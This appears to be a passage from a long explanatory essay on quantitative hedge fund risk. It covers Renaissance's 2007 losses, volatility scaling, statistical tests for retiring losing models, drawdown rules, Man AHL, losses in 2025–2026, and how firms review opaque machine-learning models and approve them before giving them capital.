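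Peter Brown told Goldman Sachs in 2023 that he was on a flight when the losses began. After landing, he joined Simons, Robert Mercer and the head of risk control, Paul Broder, at the office. Simons was interpreting every small movement in the graphs and wanted to cut risk sharply. Broder also wanted to cut, and Mercer was not against it. Brown argued that other funds were dumping similar positions and driving prices to ridiculous levels, and that Renaissance should if anything buy more. He lost the argument three to one, but the firm cut more slowly than it otherwise would have.

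| | Fin24 (2016) | Zuckerman (2019) | Brown (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Renaissance cut? | No, though it was about to | Yes | Yes, at a slower pace |
| Who disagreed? | Nobody mentioned | Some people, who complained after the recovery | Brown, at the time |
| Lesson | Leave the models alone | Simons would cut again | Keep enough in reserve to hang on |

All three accounts agree that the loss was frightening, that senior people wanted to reduce risk, and that prices came back. Brown and Zuckerman also agree that Simons was scared. The accounts differ on whether Renaissance actually sold, but it most likely did. Brown was in the room, and his version includes an awkward admission for a firm that lists "no interference" among its principles. Zuckerman's version, which draws on long interviews with Simons, supports Brown's. The insiders behind the 2016 article may have been further from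 the decision.

The accounts may also concern different funds. Fin24 described Medallion, Zuckerman's story covers both Medallion and the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, and Brown did not specify. A Bloomberg profile from November 2007 reported that the institutional fund kept its positions for months or longer, while Medallion turned its holdings over dozens of times a year. MIT Technology Review's *The Blow-Up* (2007) reported that a fund lost 8.7% in the first part of August, and that Simons then wrote to investors that the month had been a "most unusual period". The fund was almost certainly the institutional one, since Medallion no longer had outside investors and the firm's other outside fund did not open until October. Renaissance could have sold shares held by one fund while still hesitating over the other, though no source reports this. Even a cut in one fund contradicts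 Simons's claim that the firm never overrides the computer.

Nobody has published the size of the cut, so outsiders can't calculate what it cost. Critics are probably right that it reduced profits, because prices did rebound, but that doesn't make the decision wrong. In the example above, a fund without reserves should cut by at least a quarter even if it thinks a rebound is quite likely, and a slow, partial cut like the one Brown described did better on average than either extreme over a wide range of probabilities. CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2020) described at least one of Simons's overrides as "panicked sales", without naming the occasion. Simons may well have panicked in August 2007, but his decision could still have been defensible.

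Brown's argument for holding was weaker than its success suggests. He pointed out that the model's forecasts were the largest he had ever seen, but a model that bets on reversals makes large forecasts after any extreme price move. If it normally forecasts that a fifth of an unusual fall will reverse, it will forecast a 2% gain after a 10% fall and a 4% gain after a 20% fall, whether forced selling or bad news caused the fall. There was better evidence in the market, where shares in strong companies were falling while shares in weak ones rose, with no news to explain either.

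Brown's record before 2007 also gave his colleagues a reason to be careful. He had dismissed the risk chief's warning before the losses of March 2000. Simons refused his resignation and told him that living through such a stressful period had made him far more valuable to the firm. Brown didn't say whether Renaissance cut its positions in 2000. He trusted the model in both crises and misjudged the risk in 2000, but he correctly expected the rebound in 2007. Internet stocks kept falling for more than two years after March 2000, so anyone who held them because prices "had to come back" would have lost heavily.

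The three-to-one vote is also less informative than it looks. When Simons was about to retire, Brown asked him whether he worried that an aggressive successor might blow the firm up. Simons answered that Brown had been aggressive only because he knew Simons was determined to reduce risk. If Simons was right, Brown might have argued for a cut himself if the final decision had been his. Someone reading the minutes of such a meeting would then overestimate Brown's confidence in the model, because he was partly arguing to offset Simons's caution.

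Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Khandani and Lo quoted. Fin24 reported that managers at several of the largest quant funds, including a $30 billion one at Goldman, were forced to cut positions, which made the losses worse. It isn't clear how much of that selling their lenders required and how much the managers chose.

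Goldman's asset managers later concluded that no one could have forecast the extent of the selling. Its chief financial officer, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Both statements were convenient for a firm with angry investors. If returns followed a bell curve, a move of 25 standard deviations would essentially never happen, so several in a row mean the estimate of the standard deviation was wrong. Khandani and Lo blamed models that measured risk from past prices and left out the effect of many funds trying to exit the same positions at once. That is a good reason for a person to distrust a model's risk estimate, but acting on it would have helped much more in July, when a fund could still have cut its positions cheaply.

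### Letting a rule make the cut

A fund can avoid an argument like the one in Brown's office by programming the cut in advance, as volatility scaling does.

The figures from Kane and Enos show how such a rule might have behaved. Suppose a program estimates volatility from the last 60 daily returns, all with equal weight, and that before the quake their standard deviation was 0.228%. After one day with a 4% loss, the estimate is

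√((59 × 0.228² + 4²) ÷ 60) ≈ 0.56%

That is about 2.5 times the old figure, so the program shrinks the positions to 40% of their original size. After a second 4% loss, the estimate reaches 0.76% and the positions fall to 30%, a 70% cut in two days that few committees would make.

The rule does not reduce the first loss, but it cuts the second from 4% to 1.6%. The overall result depends on how prices move next. This table adds up the four daily returns, again ignoring trading costs.

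| After the two 4% losses | Full positions throughout | With volatility scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Two days of 3% gains | −2% | −3.9% |
| Two more days of 4% losses | −16% | −7.8% |

The volatility rule costs 1.9% when prices rebound and saves 8.2% when they keep falling. If these are the only two outcomes, using the rule improves the expected return when the chance of further losses is above about 19%. In August 2007, both the rule and an override by a frightened manager would have lost money because they would have sold after the fall and held very little when prices recovered.

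The fund also gives up returns after the missed rebound, because the four extreme days stay in a 60-day estimate for about three months. During that time it holds little more than a quarter of its normal positions. Kane and Enos's portfolio had been earning an average of 0.036% a day, so three months at that size would give up roughly another 1.6%. The extreme days then drop out of the estimate one after another, and the program nearly quadruples its positions within a week, although nothing has happened in the market. A 10-day estimate would restore the positions after two weeks, but it would also cut them to 18% of normal after a single 4% loss.

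A rule still has advantages over a meeting. Researchers can test it on past prices, including falls that kept going. It also restores the positions automatically, so the cut needs no expiry date. It works best for fast losses, because a fund that loses a little every month for years may never show a jump in volatility.

A rule that aims for constant risk is weakest in the calm before a crisis. The volatility of US shares had declined for years before 2007, and Khandani and Lo noted that low estimates of volatility were used to justify more leverage. A program following the rule would have increased its positions throughout that period, so they would have been largest at the start of August. A limit on total leverage, regardless of the volatility estimate, would have prevented some of this increase but lowered returns in the good years.

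Automating risk cuts doesn't stop funds from all selling at once, either. In Khandani and Lo's account, the first sales triggered other funds' loss limits and deleveraging policies, which caused the second wave of selling. Sales affect prices the same way whether a program or a nervous executive orders them. Twenty funds with the same 60-day rule would sell closer together than twenty committees, because committees take different amounts of time to decide.

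A fund also chooses how quickly the rule acts. A program that scales in real time, as Man AHL's does, can start selling during a fall instead of waiting for the next day. That should help in a slide that lasts for weeks, but if the fall reverses within hours, the program risks selling low and buying back higher. A fund can also cap how much the program may cut in one day. With a cap of 25%, the positions in the example would have been at 75% on the second day and about 56% on the third. The fund would then have lost 7% over the first two days instead of 5.6%, but kept nearly twice as much of the book for the first day of the rebound.

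## Deciding whether a losing model has stopped working

A fund can lose 3% one year and 2% the next without a coding fault, a news event or a jump in volatility. Its staff then have to decide whether the losses are bad luck or the model's forecasts no longer work. Forecasts do stop working, because other traders copy them or markets change, but sound models also lose money for years.

### The limits of a track record

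Suppose a sound model has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and a volatility of 10%, so it earns on average 5% a year above cash. Assume for now that its returns are independent and follow a bell curve. Over n years, its expected return is 5n percent, with a standard deviation of 10√n percent. The expected return is therefore 0.5√n standard deviations above zero, which determines the chance of a loss over any period.

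| Length of record | Chance of a loss, Sharpe ratio 0.5 | Chance of a loss, Sharpe ratio 1 | Chance of a loss, worthless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 31% | 16% | 50% |
| 3 years | 19% | 4% | 50% |
| 5 years | 13% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 years | 6% | 0.1% | 50% |

A firm that runs 20 unrelated models, each with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, should expect about six to lose money in any one year and about four over any three years, even if nothing is wrong.

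A Sharpe ratio estimated from n years of returns has a standard error of roughly 1/√n, so telling 0.5 from zero at two standard errors takes (2/0.5)² = 16 years. At 10% annual volatility, detecting a software fault that costs 5% a year takes just as long. Even after 16 years, half of all sound models, those with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, will miss the two-standard-error mark because of below-average luck. Limiting the chance of each mistake (dismissing a sound model or keeping a worthless one) to 5% takes about 43 years.

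A shorter record still shifts the odds. If the staff start the year thinking there is a 10% chance that the model is worthless, and it then loses 10%, that chance rises to 17%, because a worthless model is 1.9 times as likely as a sound one to lose that much. A 20% loss would raise it to about 25%. A colleague who started at 40% would be at 55% after the 10% loss. Two people can therefore reasonably disagree, after the same bad year, about whether the model is probably worthless.

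Real returns don't follow a bell curve, but occasional large losses matter less than people might expect. Harvey, Rattray and Van Hemert (2021), in *Strategic Risk Management*, gave a simulated fund a 1% chance each month of a sudden loss equal to one year's standard deviation, and this had only a limited effect on its chance of a deep drawdown. Losing streaks matter more. If each month's return has a correlation of 0.1 with the previous month's, the long-run variance is about 1.1/0.9 times what it would be if months were independent, and the 16 years become nearly 20. Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, warned that firms that wrongly assume independent, bell-curve returns dismiss up to three times more skilled managers than they intended.

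Changing markets are a harder problem, because a longer record may not help. A model with a Sharpe ratio of 1 for ten years and zero for the next three has a 13-year average of 0.77, which is still nearly three standard errors above zero. Dropping the first ten years leaves only three, which is too few to judge.

Bonacorsi (2026) shows mathematically in *Certified Alpha Capacity* that an edge can also fade before anyone has good evidence that it existed. Suppose a model starts with a Sharpe ratio of 1 that halves every two years. Even a test that gives the early, better years the most weight would on average reach only about 1.2 standard errors, no matter how long the fund waited.

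Testing a model's forecasts directly can be much faster than testing the fund's profit. A model that ranks 500 shares makes 500 predictions a day, and a reviewer can correlate each day's ranking with the next day's returns. If that daily correlation averages 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average is two standard errors above zero after only (2 × 0.15/0.03)² = 100 trading days.

Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, built a retirement rule on this daily correlation. Each day, the rule makes an imaginary bet that a forecast's edge no longer covers its trading costs, and it retires the forecast when the winnings grow large enough. It sets each bet before the day's result is known, so checking every day does not add false alarms. The rule also guarantees a minimum average time before it wrongly retires a sound forecast, whoever proposed the forecast.

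Accurate forecasts don't guarantee a profit. In a test on Chinese shares, the forecasts that passed the companion admission test fastest were bets on short-term reversals, which were not profitable after costs. A trend follower with positions in a few hundred markets, many held for months, gets far fewer independent results than a model that ranks shares daily.

### Evidence besides the returns

A reviewer can start by checking whether the loss fits the model's known exposures. Suppose a trend-following fund loses 12% in a year when an index of similar funds loses 10%. If the fund normally moves 0.9% for every 1% move in the index, the index accounts for 9 points of the loss and leaves 3 unexplained. If the unexplained part of the fund's return has a yearly standard deviation of 4%, a 3-point shortfall is ordinary. If the index had been flat, the whole 12% loss would be unexplained. That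 is three standard deviations, and the reviewer should suspect something specific to the fund.

Losses at similar funds make a fault in the fund's own model less likely, but they don't show that the strategy still works, because every fund that uses the same pattern will lose if the pattern has disappeared.

Trading costs are easier to check because the fund can measure them on every order. If a model earns 0.05% per trade before costs of 0.02%, its profit is 0.03%. If costs rise to 0.04%, profit falls by two-thirds to 0.01%, even though the forecasts are as accurate as before. Trading more slowly or running a smaller fund might fix that, but a new forecast probably would not.

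Crowding is harder to measure, since funds do not publish their positions. Signs of it include fast growth in the assets of similar funds, rising correlation with them, and prices that move before the fund has finished trading.

The reviewer should also ask whether the original reason for the forecast still holds. AQR, one of the largest quant managers, faced this question when it lost money between 2018 and 2020 on value investing, which means buying shares that look cheap relative to company accounts and shorting expensive ones. AQR kept value in its models, and its co-founder Cliff Asness defended it publicly. The length of the losing run was weak evidence against value. Advisor Perspectives' *Ignored Risks of Factor Investing* had warned in October 2018 that even portfolios combining several factors like value could underperform for a decade.

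Separating the effects of earnings and valuations gives better evidence. Suppose cheap shares trade at 10 times earnings and expensive ones at 20 times. Both groups' earnings grow by 5% over a year, but the ratios move to 9 and 24. Cheap shares lose 5.5% and expensive ones gain 26%, so a fund that owns the first group and shorts the second loses 31.5% of the amount in each. The whole loss came from investors paying less for the cheap group's earnings and more for the expensive group's. If the ratios had stayed at 10 and 20 while the cheap companies' earnings fell by 5.5% and the expensive companies' rose by 26%, the fund would have lost the same amount, but the market would have been right to value the cheap companies less.

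A loss caused by a widening price gap leaves the reason for value investing intact and even strengthens the forecast. But a value manager can repeat this argument every year that the gap keeps widening, so a firm should decide in advance what earnings results would change its mind.

### Drawdown rules and their false alarms

Many investors and firms use a simpler test and act when a drawdown passes a set limit. The limit has to be generous because most managers are in drawdown most of the time, as *What a CAIA Member Should Know* points out. The maximum drawdown is also prone to error because it is a single number from a single run of data. Harding made that objection for the systematic firm Winton in *The Pros and Cons of Drawdown as a Statistical Measure of Risk*.

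The best-known work by people connected with Man AHL is the chapter on drawdowns by Harvey and colleagues. It grew out of *Drawdowns* (2020), in which Van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues, several of whom worked for Man Group or Man AHL, simulated a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and volatility of 10%. The fund had a 43% chance of a drawdown of at least 20% at some point in ten years, and a 10% chance of one of at least 30%. When they instead used two-year stretches of actual US share returns, adjusted to the same volatility and Sharpe ratio, the chance of a 20% drawdown rose to 55%.

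Duration can be just as misleading. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, calculated how long the current drawdown at the end of a ten-year record should have lasted. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, there is a 5% chance that it has lasted seven years or more. For a model with a higher Sharpe ratio, S, they give two approximate limits that a sound model exceeds only 5% of the time:

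length = 2.14/S² years

depth = 1.5/S yearly standard deviations

With a Sharpe ratio of 1 and volatility of 10%, the limits are about two years and 15%. A drawdown past either limit could mean that the model was unlucky, that its Sharpe ratio was always lower than the fund thought, or that the bell curve understates the risk. The test can't distinguish bad luck from an overestimated Sharpe ratio.

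Rej and two colleagues suggest lowering the assumed Sharpe ratio, S, until the observed drawdown is at the 5% limit, which is 1.5/S standard deviations. A 20% drawdown is two standard deviations, so 1.5/S = 2 and S is 0.75. On this evidence the manager would lower the assumed Sharpe ratio by a quarter, from 1 to 0.75, rather than conclude that the model is worthless. All three worked at Capital Fund Management, a quant firm that benefits when investors are patient, but anyone can check their formulas.

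Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, reproduced those results and extended them to different trading styles. He compared the maximum drawdown that one in ten sound funds with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would exceed over three years. For a simulated strategy that bets on reversals or calm markets, this drawdown was 32% deeper than if returns followed a bell curve. For a trend follower, the depth hardly changed, but the longest recovery was 8% longer. Uncertainty about the Sharpe ratio had a broader effect, because a ratio of 1 measured over three years is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.7.

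He advises managers to consider cutting a strategy when its drawdown passes the one-in-ten level. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and 10% volatility, that level is a 24.5% drawdown within three years. A firm with 20 sound models would expect two to pass it, so passing it is a better reason to review a model than to retire it.

Harvey and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake in a pool of simulated managers, half with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and half with zero. The table shows the results after ten years for different maximum drawdown limits.

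| Drawdown limit | Sound managers dismissed | Worthless managers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 1% | 82% |
| 34% | 5% | 64% |
| 30% | 10% | 51% |
| 26% | 19% | 37% |
| 23% | 29% | 26% |

None of these limits works well. With the 30% limit, half of the worthless managers are still in place after ten years of data. A rule based on total return was slightly better, dismissing 22% of the sound managers and keeping 21% of the worthless ones when the firm replaced half the pool. The rule weights every month of the record equally, which is right if a manager's skill never changes.

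Drawdown rules are more useful when skill can disappear, because they respond more to recent losses. In another simulation, every manager started out skilled and had a 0.5% chance each month of becoming worthless. For the same number of replacements, checking drawdowns every month produced a higher Sharpe ratio than checking total returns.

A fixed limit also becomes unfair over time, because even a sound fund will eventually hit it. Harvey and colleagues recommend raising the limit with the square root of the fund's age. A 10% limit at one year would become 20% at four years and 30% at nine.

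### Choosing a response

The firm also has to consider what each mistake costs. Suppose a sound model earns 5% a year above cash after costs, one that has stopped working loses 2% a year in trading costs, and another available model reliably earns 3%.

| Response | Yearly return if the model is sound | Yearly return if it is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 5% | −2% |
| Halve the positions by a fixed rule | 2.5% | −1% |
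| Reweight, moving half the capital to the other model | 4% | 0.5% |
| Retire it and hold cash | 0% | 0% |
| Retire it and use the other model | 3% | 3% |

If p is the chance that the model has stopped working, keeping it earns 5 − 7p percent on average. That beats cash until p reaches 71%, but the other model only until 29%. In the earlier example, a 10% loss raised p to 17%, so keeping the model would still be right. The decision depends at least as much on the quality of the alternative as on the losses, so a firm with no good replacement should tolerate much more doubt about its old model.

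Harvey and Liu (2020) proposed a statistical test that lets investors choose the ratio of false positives to false negatives instead of using the usual 5% significance level. They found that existing methods lacked the power to detect managers who outperform.

Halving the positions never gives the best average return in the table, because its return is always halfway between those of holding and moving to cash. Harvey and colleagues simulated a rule that halved a manager's allocation at a drawdown limit and restored it after the manager recovered half of the loss. The rule also reduced the return, though it slightly improved the Sharpe ratio. Halving makes sense if the fund can't afford a further loss or needs time to research a replacement. Keeping a doubtful model at a small size also provides fresh results from real trading.

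To stop AI agents from judging the forecasts they propose, Qu and colleagues fixed the test in advance and put it out of the agents' reach. It makes sense to separate human researchers from the test in the same way when a firm decides whether to retire their models.

### Refitting a model to its last losses

Researching a better version of the model also risks overfitting it to past data. After three years of losses, researchers know exactly which trades went wrong, and with enough attempts they can usually find a rule that would have avoided them.

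Suppose researchers try 20 unrelated changes to a losing model, none of which has any real value. Over three years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is 1/√3, or 0.58, so the best of the 20 versions will show a ratio of about 1.1 on average, by luck alone. There is also a 37% chance that at least one will be more than two standard errors above zero. Variations on one model resemble each other, so the real figures would be lower, but the winner will still look better than it is. As *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) notes, reporting only the winning version doesn't remove this bias, because the earlier trials still influenced the choice. Setting some data aside for a final test helps only until the researchers have used it several times.

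A firm can limit the damage by recording how many versions the researchers tried and requiring a reason for the change that does not depend on the recent losses. The new version should also work in other markets and in years before the losses began. If it helps only in the past three years, it is probably overfit to them.

Moving capital between models can repeat the mistake on a larger scale. Arnott, Kalesnik and Wu (2018) found in *The Folly of Hiring Winners and Firing Losers* that investors would have done better to fire recent winners and hire recent losers than to do the opposite. Their employer, Research Affiliates, sells strategies that buy what has become cheap, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. The finding is also about outside managers, not models, and a losing manager may recover more easily than a forecast that competitors have copied.

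### Man AHL after 2009

Man AHL's main trend-following fund lost 16.8% in 2009, 1.61% in 2012 and 2.63% in 2013, according to Institutional Investor's *Sandy Rattray's Scientific Mind*. It then gained 31.83% in 2014. An investor with $100 in the fund at the end of 2011 had about $96 two years later and $126 a year after that.

Lovell (2014), in *Man Group Expands quant powerhouse*, gives the most useful account of the firm's thinking because he interviewed Sargaison and Rattray, then AHL's chief executive, before the recovery. They discussed three explanations for trend following's poor results since 2008. The first was that too much money was chasing trends. Man rejected this, perhaps because the industry's $300 billion was small compared with the markets it traded. The second was that markets had started moving together, which left fewer independent bets. The third was that central banks'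 stop-start interventions kept reversing trends. AHL followed trends lasting one to three months, and Sargaison thought the interventions came at about the same intervals, so prices often turned just after the fund had built up its positions.

Someone who accepted the third explanation could have changed the model to follow slower or faster trends. But that would have fitted the model to one unusual episode and might have hurt returns once the central banks stopped.

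Man instead kept about 80% of the flagship strategies in trend following and added 30 or 40 markets a year. It offered a separate fund, with about two-thirds of its models in other styles, for investors who wanted something different. The firm had found that trends remained profitable in markets without futures, such as electricity and interest rate swaps in emerging economies. A strategy trading these markets had an average return above 15%, with similar volatility, and had made money for eight years in a row, a streak Rattray called "one of those things you feel fear about".

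That was decent evidence that the original reason for trend following still held, partly because Man had not searched for it after the losses. The firm began grouping these trades for administrative reasons and noticed the better trends by accident. But Man was selling the strategy when it gave these figures, so it had a strong incentive to blame markets rather than its models.

Outside evidence also supported patience. *Two centuries of trend following* (2014) tested long-term trends on much older prices and found that the flat results since 2011 were not exceptional and the 1940s had been much worse. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.7, a typical drawdown lasts about two years (1/0.7²), and four years is not unusual.

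Man's decision to hold was reasonable given the evidence available in 2013, and it would have been reasonable even if 2014 had brought another bad year instead of a gain. Rattray also said that some rivals had moved into strategies resembling carry trades, which earn steady income from bonds or high-yielding currencies, and then lost heavily when markets reversed in 2013. Abandoning a losing model can be expensive if the replacement was chosen for its good recent results.

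### The losses of 2025 and 2026

Among Renaissance's outside funds, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund lost nearly 6% in June 2025 and 5.1% in July, and Institutional Diversified Alpha lost 3.9% in July. The July figures come from an unnamed source who spoke to Business Insider, and Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies suffers another tough month amid quant headwinds* (2025) repeated them.

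The equities fund had lost about 11% in two months but was still up 5.6% for the year, so it had gained about 18% by the end of May. If its volatility is around 10% and its Sharpe ratio is 0.5, Landolfi's figures imply an even chance of a drawdown of at least 9% in any single year. Qube, Engineers Gate and Man Group also lost money that summer, which suggests a shared cause. Renaissance's outside funds had also lost money over 2020, but a sound model with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 should have about two losing years in six. The size of the 2020 losses is stronger evidence against the models than the number of losing years. These results don't show whether anyone at Renaissance overrode a model.

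Trend followers had a different problem in early April 2025, when share prices plunged after President Trump announced broad tariffs, then jumped when he paused most of them a week later. Suppose a trend follower owns $100 million of shares, loses 10% in the fall, and then switches to a $50 million short position. A 9% rebound costs it another $4.5 million, bringing its loss to $14.5 million. An investor who held the shares throughout would have lost about $2 million.

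A loss like that fits the strategy's known weakness, so it is poor evidence that trend following has stopped working. Mannix (2025), in *Trend followers search for answers after a year to forget*, reported that by December quants were researching ways to make the strategy less vulnerable to reversals. Such research can be worthwhile, but a filter that would have avoided the April 2025 loss needs testing on many other reversals, including those where selling early was right.

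The selloff in AI-related shares in the fall of 2026 produced large losses, but many of the published figures do not separate quant funds from other hedge funds. For example, hedge funds as a whole lost more than 3% on average in the week ending November 20, according to JPMorgan data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* (2026).

Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, published on November 25 and citing Bloomberg, gives estimates of systematic funds' trading, not their returns. Goldman Sachs's trading desk expected trend followers to sell about $68 billion of shares over the next five trading days. Funds that target a fixed level of volatility had sold about $400 billion since mid-October. Both types of fund sell by rule, so sales this large can happen without any override.

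The clearest figures on quant returns from that period come from China. All six long-only strategies tracked by the brokerage China Merchants Futures lost more than 10% in October, while market-neutral ones lost 3% to 5%. *Chinese Hedge Funds Suffered Double-Digit Losses in October's AI Selloff* (2026) took the figures for the six strategies from the news site Disruption Banking.

The market-neutral losses are more informative, because a fund that only buys shares will lose money in a falling market even if its forecasts are good. For a market-neutral fund with 8% annual volatility, a 5% loss in one month is about 2.2 standard deviations. A model that has stopped working is only about 1.4 times as likely as a sound one to have a month that bad, so a reviewer who previously saw a 10% chance that the model had failed should raise it to about 13%.

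Crowding deserves more of the reviewer's attention. Assets in Chinese quant funds had more than doubled in less than a year, to over 2.6 trillion yuan. If many funds were selling the same shares in October, prices may rebound as they did in August 2007, but each fund will probably earn less from its forecasts while so much money follows similar ones.

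## Reviewing models and AI agents that people cannot fully explain

Some of the checks on a losing model depend on knowing why it should make money. With a value strategy, for example, a reviewer can compare companies' earnings with their share prices. Reviewers can't do that kind of check on a model that adds up thousands of weak patterns, or on one whose patterns a machine-learning program found on its own in years of data. People can read every line of the code and still be unable to explain why the fund owns copper today.

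Suppose a model averages 1,000 independent forecasts, each with a correlation of 0.002 with the next day's return. The average has a correlation of 0.002 × √1,000, or about 0.063. It takes roughly (2/c)² independent observations for a correlation of c to be two standard errors above zero, which is 1,000,000 for a single forecast but 1,000 for the average. A reviewer can therefore have good evidence that the model predicts returns but almost none that any particular forecast does. Explaining one forecast doesn't help much either, because removing it would lower the combined correlation by only 0.05%.

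Renaissance and D. E. Shaw both look for patterns of this kind. Brown's example was the slight link between cloudy weather in Paris and French share prices. The Financial Times reported that D. E. Shaw aimed to find patterns too faint for other quants to have exploited, hoard as many as possible and trade on them until they stopped being profitable.

### What a reviewer can still test

The most useful test is to run the model on data that nobody used to build it. If researchers fitted it to prices up to 2020, the reviewer can run it on 2021 to 2025. The reviewer needs the data as they stood at the time, because companies later revise their accounts. Jupiter Asset Management's head of systematic equities said in Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* (2026) that the firm has collected live data for 20 years and knows exactly what it would have had on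 any given day.

Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, make this test much harder. A language model released in 2026 learned from text that describes what the coronavirus did to airlines, so its advice to sell airline shares in January 2020 is not evidence that it can forecast. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary by a university teacher, cites research in which the performance of such strategies fell by 50% or more on unseen data. A fair test uses only data from after the model's training text ends. A fund that switches to a newer language model every six months restarts that period each time, so it may never have more than a few months of clean results.

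A second test is to change the inputs slightly. Suppose a model's target position in copper is $25 million, and raising yesterday's price by 0.1% cuts it to $5 million. The model is probably responding to chance patterns in the data used to fit it. Reviewers can test a model's settings the same way. If a signal has a Sharpe ratio of 0.9 when it uses 60 days of prices and 0.1 when it uses 55, the 0.9 was probably luck. Kinlay, in *Agentic Workflows for Alpha Research*, also recommends splitting the results by type of market and by part of the sample, and checking how quickly higher trading costs reduce the profit. Removing inputs one at a time can mislead, though. If two data feeds carry the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

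The reviewer can also measure how much of the return comes from known risks, in the same way that an index can account for part of a fund's loss. If 4 of the 6 points that a new signal earned in a year came from moving with a simple value strategy, the fund could have bought those 4 more cheaply. Huan Liu and three colleagues had an AI agent search for new stock-picking signals. Standard models of known patterns explained most of its discoveries, although a few added something new, according to Quantpedia's *Can AI Do Financial Research?*

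A model fitted to data up to 2025 has been fitted to the 2008 crash, so to test how it behaves in stressed markets, researchers can refit it without 2008 and then run it on that year. They can also simulate conditions that have never occurred, such as tripled trading costs and a correlation of 1 between all shares, and measure how much the model would try to sell. This won't predict the next crisis, but it can show whether the model would respond to one by trying to sell more in a day than the market could absorb.

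The last test is a small live trial. In 2016 Man AHL was trying out new algorithms with research seed capital before using clients' money, according to *Man AHL investors profit from artificial intelligence*. Bridgewater Associates, a large American hedge fund manager, tested its machine-learning strategy with about $100 million from late 2023 and opened a fund of almost $2 billion in July 2024 (Basak, 2024, *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*).

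A seven-month trial can't establish that the forecasts work. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over that period is about 1.3, so an excellent strategy and a worthless one could easily have the same results. But the trial can show whether the data arrive on time and whether trading costs match the estimates. It also makes mistakes cheaper, since a fault that loses 5% would cost $5 million in the trial and $100 million in the full fund.

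### Approval before a model gets money

If a fund sends 5,000 orders a day, reviewing each for one minute would take 83 hours per trading day, and a fast strategy would miss its opportunity while it waited. The firm therefore reviews the model when it first receives money instead of reviewing each order. Spread over the roughly 1.25 million orders sent in the first year, 200 hours of review is only about 0.6 seconds per order, but reviewers can spend those hours on the code and the tests, where a single fault could affect every order.

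The approval needs to cover everything that can change a trade, including the code, its parameters, the data sources and the model's capital limit. It should also state the results expected in live trading. *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*, AI Street's interview with the portfolio manager Ziang Fang, describes monitoring tools at Man Numeric that compare a signal's live performance with the research and track how fast the signal is expected to fade. Man Group has since merged Man Numeric, its stock-picking business, with AHL. AHL's investors neither approve new models nor hear about them, so they depend on the firm's own reviewers.

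An approval is worth little if someone can change the model afterward, as happened at Two Sigma. The firm kept the code of its live models in a secure file called the Jar, which only its engineering team could update. But researchers stored the models' parameters in a separate database, which they and other staff could edit without approval, according to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*. Suppose a committee approves a forecast that gives 90% weight to a new signal and 10% to an existing one. Anyone who can swap those weights can turn the forecast into a near-copy of the existing signal without changing the code.

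Between 2021 and 2023, one employee made dozens of unauthorized changes that affected 14 live models, according to *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint*, the law firm Carlton Fields' summary of the SEC's findings. In a separate complaint against him, the SEC alleged that the altered models mimicked existing forecasts while he claimed they produced unique insights, as BrokersView's *SEC Charges Quantitative Model Developer with $165 Million Investment Model Fraud* (2025) reported. A committee that counts such a copy as an independent model will underestimate the models' combined risk.

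The changes cost some clients about $165 million and gave others more than $400 million in unintended gains. A reviewer who looked only at total profit would have had no reason to investigate. Employees had recognized the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not address it until August 2023, according to Newsfile's *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities*. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing. A simple program that compared the live parameters with the approved ones every morning would probably have caught the first change within a day.

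### Does a position need a reason?

Martin Lueck, who helped build AHL and later co-founded the systematic firm Aspect Capital, thinks investors should be able to explain the logic behind a portfolio. He is willing to use machine learning to organize data and test ideas, but he would not put capital into a strategy whose sources of return are opaque. Hedgeweek's *Quant veteran cautions against full AI control in hedge fund trading*, which relays his interview with the Financial Times, also reports that he left AHL in the 1990s partly because its models had become "black box" systems. It contrasts him with Cliff Asness of AQR, who has described the industry as increasingly willing to "surrender" to machines.

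A stated reason has some statistical value, because a pattern that has one should be more likely to be real before anyone tests it. Suppose that 1% of unexplained patterns and 10% of patterns with a good reason behind them are real, and that a test passes 80% of the real ones. The table shows the share of passing patterns that are real, depending on how many worthless patterns the test lets through.

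| | Test passes 5% of worthless ideas | Test passes 0.1% of worthless ideas |
|---|---|---|
| No stated reason | 14% | 89% |
| Good reason stated beforehand | 64% | 99% |

A strict enough test can be more useful than a good explanation of why a strategy works, which supports the approach of Renaissance and D. E. Shaw. But the stricter test needs about two and a half times as much data to pass the same share of strategies that really work. That means 21 months instead of eight for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 3, and 62 years instead of 25 for one with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the kind of trading each person does, since fast traders can collect enough data to do without an explanation and a trend follower like Aspect never will.

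Gary Collier, Man Group's chief technology officer, makes a similar distinction. He said Man typically holds positions for days, weeks or months and can ultimately explain all its trading decisions, unlike high-frequency firms whose huge neural networks produce inscrutable outputs. His comments appear in *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth in Token Spending*, The Transcript Desk's transcript of a Bloomberg podcast from July 2026.

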